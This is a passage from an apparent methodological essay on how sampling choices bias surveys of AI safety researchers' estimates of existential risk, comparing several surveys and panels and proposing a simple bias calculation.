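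Without the five declared MIRI respondents, 39 people remain, and their average is (22 × 27.8 + 17 × 44.6) / 39, or about 35%. Removing MIRI narrows the 17-point gap between the two surveys by five points. Keeping MIRI in the sample but cutting its weight to the 2% it had in 2020 gives about 36%. If everyone else averaged 23%, MIRI staff would have had to make up about 30% of the sample, or 13 people instead of five, to explain the whole gap.

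With or without the five, the median answer to the second question is 30%, three times the 2020 median. A few very high answers can raise a mean, but they can't account for a difference this large between two medians.

The 2020 mean of 23% is not directly comparable with the 27.8% mean for the 22 people who declared an affiliation other than MIRI. The 2020 figure includes the 32 people who declared no affiliation, while the 27.8% leaves out the 17 who declared none in the other survey, whose answers were higher. Comparing the two figures would make MIRI respondents appear to account for most of the difference between the surveys. The comparison would be fair only if both surveys left out the people with no declared affiliation, and nobody has published the 2020 answers in a form that allows this.

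A better objection is that some of the 17 may have been MIRI staff who preferred not to say so. In the anonymised answers, six of the 17 gave 60% or more. It is unlikely that all six worked at MIRI, since one described their work as governance or strategy and another said they had not done a lot of safety research. But even removing all six, along with the five who said they worked there, leaves 32 people with a mean of 26% and a median of 21%. That mean is still a little above the 2020 mean, and the median is about twice the 2020 median.

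MIRI's weight in the 2021 result came mainly from Bensinger's decision to invite its whole research team and only six other groups. About 17 of the 117 people on his list worked at MIRI, or 15%. At the overall response rate, around six of them would have answered, and five said that they had. Bensinger made a similar check to see whether his colleagues had replied more readily than others, and they don't seem to have done so. The 2020 list was longer and more varied, so MIRI's share of it was probably smaller, although the organisers did not publish how many people they invited from MIRI.

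People outside MIRI were also more pessimistic than one EA Forum reader had expected. Before Bensinger released his results, the reader predicted that answers to his first question, on the risk from too little technical safety research, would average about 40% among MIRI staff and about 7% among everyone else. The actual figures, among people who declared an affiliation, were 70% and 19%. The reader then compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates and found that only about three were higher, even though most of the earlier ones came from people at the same organisations.

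### What else changed between the surveys

That leaves about 12 points of the gap between the means unexplained. The 2020 question was broader, which should have raised its answers. It covered misuse and war as well as AI systems with the wrong goals, and its definition was loose enough to include a disaster that better AI might have prevented.

However, the wording may have had the opposite effect. The 2020 survey asked about an "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have read as human extinction, although the survey defined it more broadly. Bensinger asked whether the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", which sounds easier to meet. In a discussion of the results, he said he would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, but others pointed out that the usual definition requires the loss of most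 of it.

The respondents' comments show that this affected their answers. One answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between two readings: a future that is good but could have been far better, and a future in which we destroy the world. That respondent would have gone lower if only the second had counted. Another answered 50% to the second question but said that 15% was closer on a narrower reading. These are only two people, but a single respondent's number could fall by more than the gap between the surveys when the definition changed.

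The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people type any probability, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of options from 0.0001% to 100%, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that having so many low options would make low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll through three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

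The answers are consistent with such an effect. A median of 10% means that at least half of the 2020 respondents chose 10% or less. In 2021, only nine of the 43 people who gave a single number on the second question chose 10% or less. Without an experiment that gives colleagues different forms, nobody can say how much of that difference the list caused. People who are unsure of their answers should be easier to influence in this way, and the median confidence in 2020 was 2 on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 6 for complete certainty. One respondent in 2021 warned that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could move the answers by tens of percentage points.

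Bensinger's own role is harder to judge. He was known to put a high probability on AI catastrophe, and the survey grew out of a forum discussion in which he had criticised someone else's low estimates. He acknowledged that people who had followed the discussion might have anchored on it or wanted to please him. The 2020 survey came out of a research training programme and a summer fellowship at FHI, so its senders were less identified with one position. One of its respondents later recalled entering 65% but feeling awkward about it, because they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%.

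Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including MIRI, would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did. If his views pulled the answers upward, they did not raise them to the level he expected. His views could still have had a smaller effect, and the result doesn't show whether some people didn't reply because of who was asking.

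The mix of invited groups may explain more. Adding OpenAI in 2021 lowered the average, since its six respondents were the least worried, and without them the mean would have been 43%. So if the groups explain the difference, it must be because of the eight organisations that only the 2020 organisers named. Bensinger pointed out that the 2020 list had fewer AI researchers and more groups for which advanced AI wasn't the main concern. People's answers do seem to vary with their work. Astral Codex Ten, whose author had seen the unpublished 2020 paper, reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and people in technology more about technical failures, with differences on the order of 10% versus 15%. In the 2021 survey, governance and strategy researchers gave a median answer of about 17% to the second question, compared with 30% for technical researchers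 outside MIRI.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, who ran the 2020 survey, could test this explanation because they had affiliations for 43 of their respondents. They published only an abbreviated version of the results, without a breakdown by organisation. In 2021 the 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which were on both lists, averaged 30%. If respondents from those three organisations also averaged around 30% in 2020, then the drop to 23% must have come from the other organisations, the independent researchers and the people who gave no affiliation. An average closer to 20% would suggest that the cause was the wording, the answer list or which people at those organisations chose to reply.

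## Conference attendees, fellowship cohorts and author lists

A survey organiser who doesn't want to compile a list of researchers can use a conference's attendance list, a training programme's cohort or the authors listed in conference proceedings. The survey's sample then reflects the choices of whoever made that list.

At an event, much of the selection happens before the survey begins. Someone decides whom to invite or admit. Some of those people can't get a visa, pay for the trip or take several days off work, and others don't think it's worth their time. Suppose that in the invented field of 1,000 researchers, whose estimates average 20%, a committee invites 200 people it knows, who average 28%. The 120 who come average 31%, because people who find the subject urgent are more willing to travel. If all 120 answered a survey, the response rate would be 100%, but the average estimate would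 be 31% instead of the field's 20%.

### The Summit's guest list

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

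The 59 were only some of the guests, and it is hard to tell what share. The closest comparison is an earlier meeting, announced in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, for which the organisers expected about 160 people. If the 2026 meeting was the same size, the results cover about 37% of those who attended. The other 100 or so either didn't answer or, as a company employee might, answered but didn't agree to publication.

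The 2023 organisers wrote in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* that they wanted a mix of people working directly on the problem and people supporting that work, so that the two groups could meet. They were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. A guest list chosen this way is sensible for a meeting but doesn't define a population. The 2026 results describe the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers", a stronger claim, though the organisers may have changed how they chose guests in the meantime. They did warn that the respondents probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that existential risks deserve attention.

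One commenter on the results objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a set of views. The commenter associated these views with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation (an AI safety centre in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an office building in Oxford). The commenter said the organisers invited people from one cluster, recommended memos by some of its most prominent members, polled the guests, and then reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. The commenter guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

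The organiser who replied agreed that this fairly described the guests at an event about existential risk. A second commenter named five groups that care about the risk but are outside the cluster: people around MIRI, PauseAI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among multiple AI systems or political forces, and people around Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

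If the figure of 30% is right, the size of the coverage error depends on what the other 70% think. If the whole cluster averages 34%, like the respondents, and everyone else averages 15%, the field's average is about 21% (0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 15). If everyone else averages 40%, it is about 38%. Some under-represented groups would raise the average and others would lower it. The five people who declared MIRI as their employer in the 2021 survey averaged 80% on its second question, while the machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% to a question much like the Summit's. It is therefore unclear whether a broader guest list would have raised or lowered the result.

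The second commenter was more worried about the average than about the missing groups. In this commenter's view, each group has only a few real leaders, so a gathering this large mixes their answers with those of people who lead much less. The commenter thought a better test of the guest list would be whether it included the sharpest critics from each group. The Summit is too narrow a sample for the first commenter, who had the whole field in mind, and too broad for the second, who had its leading thinkers in mind.

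The guest list also affects the spread of answers. Half of the Summit's respondents put the date by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs between 2031 and 2036. Another reader compared this with a chart from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, on which the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys used different thresholds and were more than two years apart, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Still, a gathering of people who think AI is an urgent issue is likely to leave out most of those who expect such automation to take a century.

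A few more guests who expected AGI soon might have reversed the result on one question. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 to 2. Work on misaligned AI taking over scored −0.14, a slight preference for fewer. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. Respondents may also have read the question differently, with some imagining a fixed budget and others a growing one.

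### Reading before answering

The memos could have affected the results regardless of who was invited, since even a perfectly representative group might answer differently after reading the same arguments. The commenter's example was AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. Several widely read memos urged more work on this risk, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it, the strongest agreement on any listed risk.

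The organiser acknowledged that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had stressed this risk, and that some people had answered after reading them. The organiser thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but lacked full data to confirm it. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start, but soon ranked all memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. The survey also arose partly from existing disagreements over resources, which many guests would already have thought about.

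*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much one evening changed an audience's answers. In March 2026 Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

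The Harvard audience was self-selected. Its median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%, well above the Summit's 25%. The questions differed, since the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

People who already knew more about the subject were less likely to raise their estimates after the talk. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it did so, compared with seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered theirs. These are small groups at a single event, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. But if Summit guests are more like the last two groups, reading a few memos probably did not change their estimates of existential risk much.

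Their priorities may have been easier to influence. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, although Kestin and Soares don't break this down by how much people knew. If the Summit's survey software recorded when each answer arrived, the organisers could compare early answers with late ones. If people who answered before the memos appeared preferred work on human takeover just as strongly as those who answered later, that would count heavily against the objection, though it would not answer the complaint about who was invited.

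### A conference that includes ethics

Another reader of the Summit results pointed out that people who worry about AI's present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential security. Bo and colleagues chose the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI because it brings ethicists and safety researchers together, while the established AI ethics conferences have fewer technical safety researchers.

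After filtering a database of attendees by research activity, they advertised on social media and searched Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers on safety, ethics, alignment and the measurement of harm. When an area had too few people, they looked for more, for example by writing to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines* to find philosophers.

Of the 93 respondents, 32 focused mainly on technical research, 26 on AI's effects on people and society, 25 on governance, and ten on philosophy and ethics. Sixty-six worked or studied at universities, including 27 students, while 18 were at nonprofits, seven in industry and two in government. The Summit described its guests as leaders, but many respondents to this survey were at the start of their careers.

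The questions also reflect a different idea of the field. Bo and colleagues asked about four dangers: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, human extinction, and biased decisions by AI tools in courts, hospitals and hiring. Respondents rated the last two as the highest risks. The Summit's organisers asked about topics such as AI takeover, AI-enabled dictatorship, bioterrorism and digital minds.

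A broad conference also has its own biases. In follow-up interviews with 17 of the respondents, one governance researcher said that IASEAI still favoured safety over ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". The extra recruitment from underrepresented groups may have corrected some of this, but it also made the size of each group depend partly on how hard the team searched for it. About a third of the respondents were technical researchers, compared with more than half of the staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount. The two figures are based on different definitions, and neither is a reliable estimate of the balance in the field.

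Mixing the channels also left Bo and colleagues without a response rate. They don't report how many people they invited or how many responses came through each channel.

The topic also affected who answered, because the survey was about research with human participants and people who value such research had more reason to respond. Bo and colleagues suspect that their interview volunteers already favoured it. They argue that hearing from more sceptics would have widened the differences they found between disciplines. That is plausible if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers, who were already less enthusiastic. If sceptics in every discipline stayed away equally, the differences might not change much.

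### One fellowship

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who needed safety researchers to compare with other AI experts. Most of the people he emailed had papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the researchers of ERA:AI, a fellowship programme in Cambridge. He sent 1,090 emails and received 111 answers.

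Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, probably eight people judging by the published percentages, and most of them came from the fellowship. Field ran the survey as an ERA fellow, with funding from the programme, so most of the safety group received the request from someone in their own programme, while most other respondents received it from a stranger. He reports a single response rate of about 10%, but the rates for fellows and NeurIPS authors may have been very different.

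A fellowship cohort is a particularly narrow sample of a field. An admissions panel chose the fellows, probably using similar criteria, and they then spent months near each other and may have shared mentors and readings. Eight people from one programme therefore tell a survey organiser less about the field than eight people from different workplaces would.

The choice of cohort may also have influenced one of the main findings. Field asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

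The fellows alone could account for much of that correlation. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, and everyone else averaged about 3.3, a gap of roughly one and a half standard deviations. Suppose the safety researchers were also one standard deviation more familiar with the term, a cautious guess for people in a safety programme. As 9% of the sample, they would then contribute about −0.12 to the correlation, around half of it, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Field partly splits the results by profession, which helps readers see this. Recalculating the correlation without the safety group would show how much of it remains.

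A different cohort might also have changed the comparison. Safety staff at a large AI company, for instance, probably know more about ordinary machine learning than Field's safety researchers, who were slightly less familiar with it than his other respondents. Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The consent form also named the fellowship where the project took place, so anyone who recognised the fellowship and disliked its aims had a reason not to take the survey.

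### A panel with entry criteria

For a Delphi study in late 2025, Saeri and colleagues chose experts by written criteria instead of from an event's guest list. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times and sees anonymous summaries of the other members' answers in between. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included those at AI laboratories, policy institutes and government agencies. Contributions could be journal articles, policy documents or widely circulated preprints.

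The eligibility rules were generous. Of the 272 participants, 269 qualified on job experience, 231 on publications, and 228 on both.

The team recruited the panel in four ways. It wrote to experts in a database it had built from conference attendees, authors and referrals, invited colleagues whom participants nominated, let anyone nominate themselves through a public form, and approached people through its professional networks. It could track only the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 people on the panel, the other 109 came by the other two routes.

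About 40% of the panel either volunteered through an open form or heard from someone in the team's networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts. The entry rules don't solve this problem, because experts with the same career qualify regardless of how worried they are.

The panel also shrank during the study, and only 214 members (79%) finished all three rounds. The organisers of a Delphi study are looking for agreement, so it matters who drops out. If panellists who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, the last round would show more agreement than the original panel had. The team made staying easier by filling in each person's earlier answers. The prospect of authorship may also have encouraged members to stay, because the paper lists 183 authors besides the five-person core team, and many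 of them had served on the panel.

Of the 227 panellists who named their type of organisation, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 for governments and 9 (4%) at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. By contrast, half of the respondents to Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey came from companies trying to build AGI.

This imbalance affects how far the panel's findings on responsibility can be generalised. The panel judged that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, bear the most responsibility for addressing the risks. Only 21 of its 227 members worked for frontier companies or governments. Frontier company employees might agree that their employers are responsible, or they might point to the customers who deploy their systems. The panel included only nine of these employees, spread over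 many questions, which is too few to show which view they hold.

Each risk had even fewer raters, because panellists judged only the risks on which they claimed expertise. 163 people were available to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 to rate environmental harm. Those 34 gave environmental harm a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 even with practical countermeasures, the same figure that dangerous AI capabilities received. Specialists in environmental harm know more about it than cybersecurity experts do, but they may also have chosen the subject because it worried them.

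All 272 panellists answered a question about which three risks worried them most, which allows a rough comparison with the specialists' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's worries but twentieth in the specialists' ratings. The specialists seem to have been less concerned about this risk than the panel as a whole, although choosing the most worrying risks and rating severity are different tasks. People who claim expertise in a risk don't always give it a higher estimate.

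### Lists of published authors

Field, Bo and Saeri and their colleagues all found some of their respondents through publications. An author list has an advantage over a guest list because outsiders can check it. Anyone can rebuild the author list from a NeurIPS conference programme, but nobody outside CEA can rebuild the Summit's guest list. An organiser can also draw names at random from an author list to get a probability sample of that list, and repeat the survey a few years later under the same rule.

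A general author list contains few safety researchers, however. About 3% of the 69,290 conference papers that Silva sorted were in the safety class. If 900 of Field's emails went to NeurIPS authors, a tenth of them answered, and 3% of those worked on safety, he would have heard from about three safety researchers. The fellowship made up for this shortage by adding people who had not been selected by the same rule. A survey organiser could instead list only people who have written safety papers, but would then have to define a safety paper.

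Even a perfect list of safety papers leaves out company staff who can't publish their work. Company employees were a minority in each of the three surveys:

| Survey | Main sources of names | At universities | At companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Conference attendees, social media, author searches | 71% | 8% |
| Field | NeurIPS authors, doctoral students, one fellowship | 66% | 16% |
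| Saeri and colleagues | Expert database, nominations, open form, networks | 45% | 17%, including 4% at frontier companies |

The categories don't match exactly, because Field offered "AI safety researcher" as an alternative to academia and industry, so a safety researcher at a company could fall outside his 16%. Missing names also can't fully explain the low figures. Bo and colleagues searched for authors of influential papers and cite evidence that industry papers attract more citations than academic ones, so their search should have found plenty of company researchers. Only seven people from industry took part, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is too few given the sector's influence. Company staff may have been less willing to take part, as well as harder to find.

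Author lists drawn from conferences also miss people who publish only on forums, some by choice. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that the AI safety community probably has some prejudice against traditional academia, because it believes much of the good work has come from elsewhere. Researchers who think so have less reason to send papers to conferences. Saeri and colleagues included some of these researchers by accepting widely circulated preprints as evidence of expertise. But someone then has to judge which preprints count as widely circulated, so an outsider can no longer rebuild the list.

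Author lists also miss newcomers because research takes time to appear. Suppose two years pass between a person's first day in the field and their first paper in a conference's proceedings. This delay would hardly matter in a field with no growth and little turnover, but McAleese's headcounts, about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of around 40% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, about half of the people in the field at any moment would have joined within the past two years (1 − 1/1.4² = 0.49), and the author list would include none of them.

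That is an upper estimate of the problem, because some of the growth McAleese reports may come from organisations he had missed before, and many newcomers have already published machine learning papers. They would appear on a general list of machine learning authors, but not on a list of people who have written about safety. The delay still matters if recent arrivals have different views, since a list of authors would describe the field as it was two years earlier.

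Entry criteria can also exclude newcomers on purpose. Saeri and colleagues' rules would have excluded someone who had worked on AI risk for 18 months and published two papers. Bo and colleagues relied on people's own descriptions of themselves to decide who could take part, and 31 respondents, a third of the total, had two years' experience or less.

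## Forum posts and the weight of rationalist and effective altruist circles

An organiser without a list of names can post a survey link online. An open call takes almost no money or effort and can reach independent researchers and newcomers who don't appear on staff pages or author lists. Because the link usually goes up on LessWrong or the EA Forum, people discussing the results often end up arguing about how much say the rationalist and effective altruist communities should have.

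### From a post to a finished form

Suppose the organiser of the invented survey posts the link on a forum, and 110 of the 1,000 researchers fill in the form. Some people drop out at each step between seeing the post and submitting the form, and those who remain are a little more worried than those who leave.

| Step | Researchers remaining | Average estimate | The 110 answers as a share of this row |
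|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 1,000 | 20% | 11% |
| Read the forum | 500 | 25% | 22% |
| Visit in the week of the post | 300 | 26% | 37% |
| Notice the post | 200 | 27% | 55% |
| Open the form | 140 | 28% | 79% |
| Finish it | 110 | 29% | |

The last column gives five possible response rates, from 11% to 79%. The organiser cannot tell which applies, because they see only the 110 finished forms. Page views would not help much, because they include students, journalists and curious outsiders as well as safety researchers.

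More than half of the error in this example comes from the first step. Forum readers average 25%, five points above the whole field, and a better title or a reminder can't fix this because the 500 researchers who don't read the forum would see neither. The remaining four points arise because some readers were away that week, scrolled past, or gave up on the form.

Forum posts also attract attention only briefly. *2022 Survey Results*, which describes a census of LessWrong readers, reports 186 answers over 28 days, with 172 in the first week, ten in the second, and two in each of the last two. A regular reader who was away for the first week probably missed it. The same series of censuses drew 3,083 answers in 2016 and only 61 in 2020. The readership is unlikely to have shrunk fiftyfold in four years, so the number of answers is a poor guide to how many people could have replied.

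An open call can also bring in people outside the field. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, posted *Survey for alignment researchers!* and asked readers to pass it on to others in the field. One reader asked whether "alignment researcher" included someone who had taken an introductory course, a trainee, or a person who had never posted on LessWrong. The company replied that the form would record these details and that it would "encourage anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

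Once readers forward a survey link, the organiser no longer knows who sees it or how it reached them. One respondent later explained that they had found the survey through the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on safety projects. They weren't sure they had done enough to call themselves an alignment researcher.

A survey's length affects who finishes it. AE Studio advertised its survey as taking 10 to 15 minutes, but one reader took 30, mostly because of the optional written questions. Another took 20 and pointed out that people who comment on a survey's length are themselves a selected group. Someone who has set aside only ten minutes is more likely to give up than someone with more time.

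### AE Studio's 125 alignment researchers

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report surveying about 125 alignment researchers, virtually all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. For each eligible respondent, their company donated 40 dollars to an AI safety organisation the respondent chose. Most respondents were under 30, and there were almost nine men for every woman. About 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

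A LessWrong reader who had started the survey and abandoned it objected that the sample probably differed greatly from what people imagine when they hear "alignment researchers". The reader expected respondents to be less involved, to value their time less, and often to lack a full-time position. Eighteen per cent of the sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but the reader suspected that many of these were small, young or informal. The reader also thought that the involvement of a little-known for-profit company would put people off or make them less candid.

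AE Studio replied with a list of organisations that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. AE Studio also argued that busy people had a reason to respond, since 15 minutes of their time raised 40 dollars for a good cause, or about 160 dollars an hour.

The list of organisations is limited evidence, because it includes every organisation with at least one respondent who was willing to name it. One person at OpenAI counts for as much as ten at a training programme. The list has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp appears twice, under its full name and its initials. Google DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI aren't on it, although their staff may have answered without naming their employer.

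The 80% funding figure is better evidence that respondents were doing real work in the field. But AE Studio counted funding "of some form", which could be a short stipend as well as a salary. The figure therefore doesn't show whether most respondents held full-time posts, which the reader had doubted.

The respondents' inexperience doesn't prove the objection either. At the growth rate implied by the headcounts in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about half of the field at any time would have joined in the past two years, compared with about 60% of AE Studio's sample. This suggests that the respondents were slightly newer than the field as a whole, but both figures are too rough to establish a ten-point difference.

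The people who volunteer for a survey are sometimes the more successful members of a group. MATS (2026), a research fellowship that trains people for AI safety work, has results from 123 former fellows who chose to answer a survey in 2025. According to the analysis, these respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. People with good news may be glad to share it with the programme that helped them, but an unfamiliar company posting a survey on a forum can't count on that goodwill.

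AE Studio published its anonymised data, and the respondent from AI Safety Camp's Slack used it to check whether experience affected the answers to one question. The comparison is in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the EA Forum version of the results. About 55% of people who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. Overall support was roughly two-thirds, which implies that about 45% of the sample had published. If 70% of the field had, a representative sample would have given about 61% (0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 75), five points lower but still a clear majority.

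The company replied that both figures were worth having and that its main results held up under this kind of filtering. This is a reasonable defence of those results, but filtering only selects among the people who answered, so it can't show what a senior researcher who never opened the form would have said.

The donation may have shaped the sample too. For the alignment survey, AE Studio made 93 donations of 40 dollars, 3,720 dollars in total, and 37 of them went to AI Safety Camp, although only seven of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with it. AE Studio noted that the camp had publicly said it needed money, and the respondent from its Slack said this was why they had filled in the form. The other recipients also came from the AI safety world. A professor who has never heard of any of them has little reason to earn them 40 dollars, so the donation is a stronger incentive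 for people already close to the community.

### When respondents mispredict their colleagues

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict what their community believed. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Berg and colleagues concluded that the community misjudges itself. The same result could arise if respondents were thinking of well-known researchers when they made their predictions, and if few of those researchers took the survey.

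The company's parallel survey of about 250 active effective altruists somewhat supports this second explanation. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but predicted that the community would favour AI risk. In the EA Forum comments, a researcher with data from much larger surveys of the movement disputed the result. Those surveys included more than 500 people working at effective altruist organisations and 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity, as AE Studio's respondents had predicted.

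AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could rate all of them highly, while the other team asked about priorities. The critic agreed that this difference might explain part of the disagreement. Still, the same community's favourite causes came out in a different order in the two surveys, and the smaller survey relied on forum posts.

The alignment researchers who responded mispredicted some of their colleagues' views, but they were accurate about which research directions their colleagues favoured. So if those who did not respond held different views on timelines, their views on research may still have been much the same as the respondents'.

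### A panel and the forum's readers

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to show compassion towards all sentient beings, asked 14 hand-picked, named researchers to respond privately to 14 statements. The group then invited readers of the EA Forum to vote on those statements and one more in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026). It received 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 per statement.

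The scale ran from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks in AI is more important than work on existential risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale, for example among animals or digital minds. CaML reports that the panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2) and the forum's readers towards disagreement (−1.2), the widest gap on any statement.

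The panel was also more divided on this statement than on any other, with a standard deviation of 3.2. In a group of 14, one person moving from one end of the scale to the other shifts the average by 0.7, so replacing two panellists could have removed much of the lean.

In a comment on the results, Howie Lempel objected to the panel's make-up. By his count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering, which together made up about half the panel. He wrote that nobody would say close to 50% of the core researchers in alignment worked on such subjects. CaML had acknowledged the skew in its caveats at the very end, but Lempel thought they understated the problem and should have come earlier.

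One of the organisers replied that the criticism was fair and offered to make the point clear at the top of the post. The organiser also thought it helped to have people who had thought deeply about s-risks anchoring the poll. That is a good reason to ask specialists for their arguments, and several of the written comments contain useful ones. It doesn't justify treating the specialists' average answer as the view of alignment researchers in general.

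The forum's readers don't represent the field either. CaML didn't require voters to be researchers, and they could vote only on the EA Forum. CaML also advertised the poll on LessWrong, and Scott Alexander, who was on the panel, shared it with readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. These audiences overlap, so advertising in three places brings in fewer new people than it seems to. Of the people who answered the 2022 LessWrong census, 48% had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

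Some readers may have skipped the poll because of its questions. One wrote under CaML's post that he wanted to take part but couldn't, because his answers might range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on what "post-AGI" or "animal suffering" meant. He also distrusted forecasts made in a few minutes, and CaML had advertised the poll as taking less than five. If other careful readers felt the same way, the votes came disproportionately from people comfortable with a quick guess.

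The two groups also differed on technical matters. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect models' inner workings. The panel was almost evenly split, at +0.4. Some panellists said the answer depends on how a developer trains the model, a qualification that voters without technical experience might not think to make.

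### The share-times-difference test

In each dispute over these samples, one side says that a group is overrepresented, and the other replies that the sample reflects the field or that the overrepresentation hardly matters. A simple calculation distinguishes the two replies.

In a second invented field, half the researchers belong to the rationalist or effective altruist communities. Members put existential risk at 35% on average and everyone else at 15%, so the field's average is 25%. An open call on the communities' forums produces a sample that is 80% members. The sample's average is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 15, or 31%, which is biased upward by six points.

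The same six points come from multiplying two differences:

bias = (members' share of the sample − members' share of the field) × (members' average − others' average)

Here that is (80% − 50%) × (35 − 15 points) = 6 points. If either difference is zero, the bias is zero.

The next table keeps members at 80% of the sample and varies the other two quantities.

| Members' share of the field | Bias if views differ by 20 points | Bias if views differ by 5 points |
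|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10 | +2.5 |
| 50% | +6 | +1.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −3 | −0.75 |

In the last row, the open call includes too few members, and the survey understates the field's concern.

The test assumes that the members who answer think like the members who don't, and likewise for non-members. An open call may well break this assumption. Suppose the members who responded averaged 40% instead of 35%, and the non-members 20% instead of 15%. The sample's average would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20, or 36%, for a total error of 11 points. Weighting the sample to the correct 50% share of members would remove the six points that come from the mix of members and non-members, and leave five.

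Applying the same calculation to CaML's panel shows how much Lempel's objection could matter. Suppose the seven panellists he had in mind averaged +3.4 on the s-risk statement and the other seven averaged −1.0, which would give the panel's overall average of +1.2. If people with such interests make up 5% of alignment researchers, the bias is (50% − 5%) × (3.4 + 1.0), or about 2.0 points. The corrected average is −0.8, not far from the forum readers' −1.2. CaML hasn't published averages for the two halves, so the ones used here are guesses, but anyone with the 14 answers could replace them with the real averages.

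Membership in these circles is loosely defined, and members' views vary. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, for example, MIRI staff gave much higher risk estimates than respondents from other organisations close to the same networks. In the larger surveys that AE Studio's critic cited, more engaged effective altruists gave AI risk higher priority than less engaged ones. A survey sample could therefore include the right overall share of members but an unrepresentative mix of them.

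### How many safety researchers belong?

To use the test, an organiser needs to know what share of safety researchers belong to these communities. Nobody seems to have published a direct count. AE Studio asked respondents to both of its surveys how involved they were in alignment, and used the answers to show that it had reached two different groups. Those answers don't show how many alignment researchers consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists.

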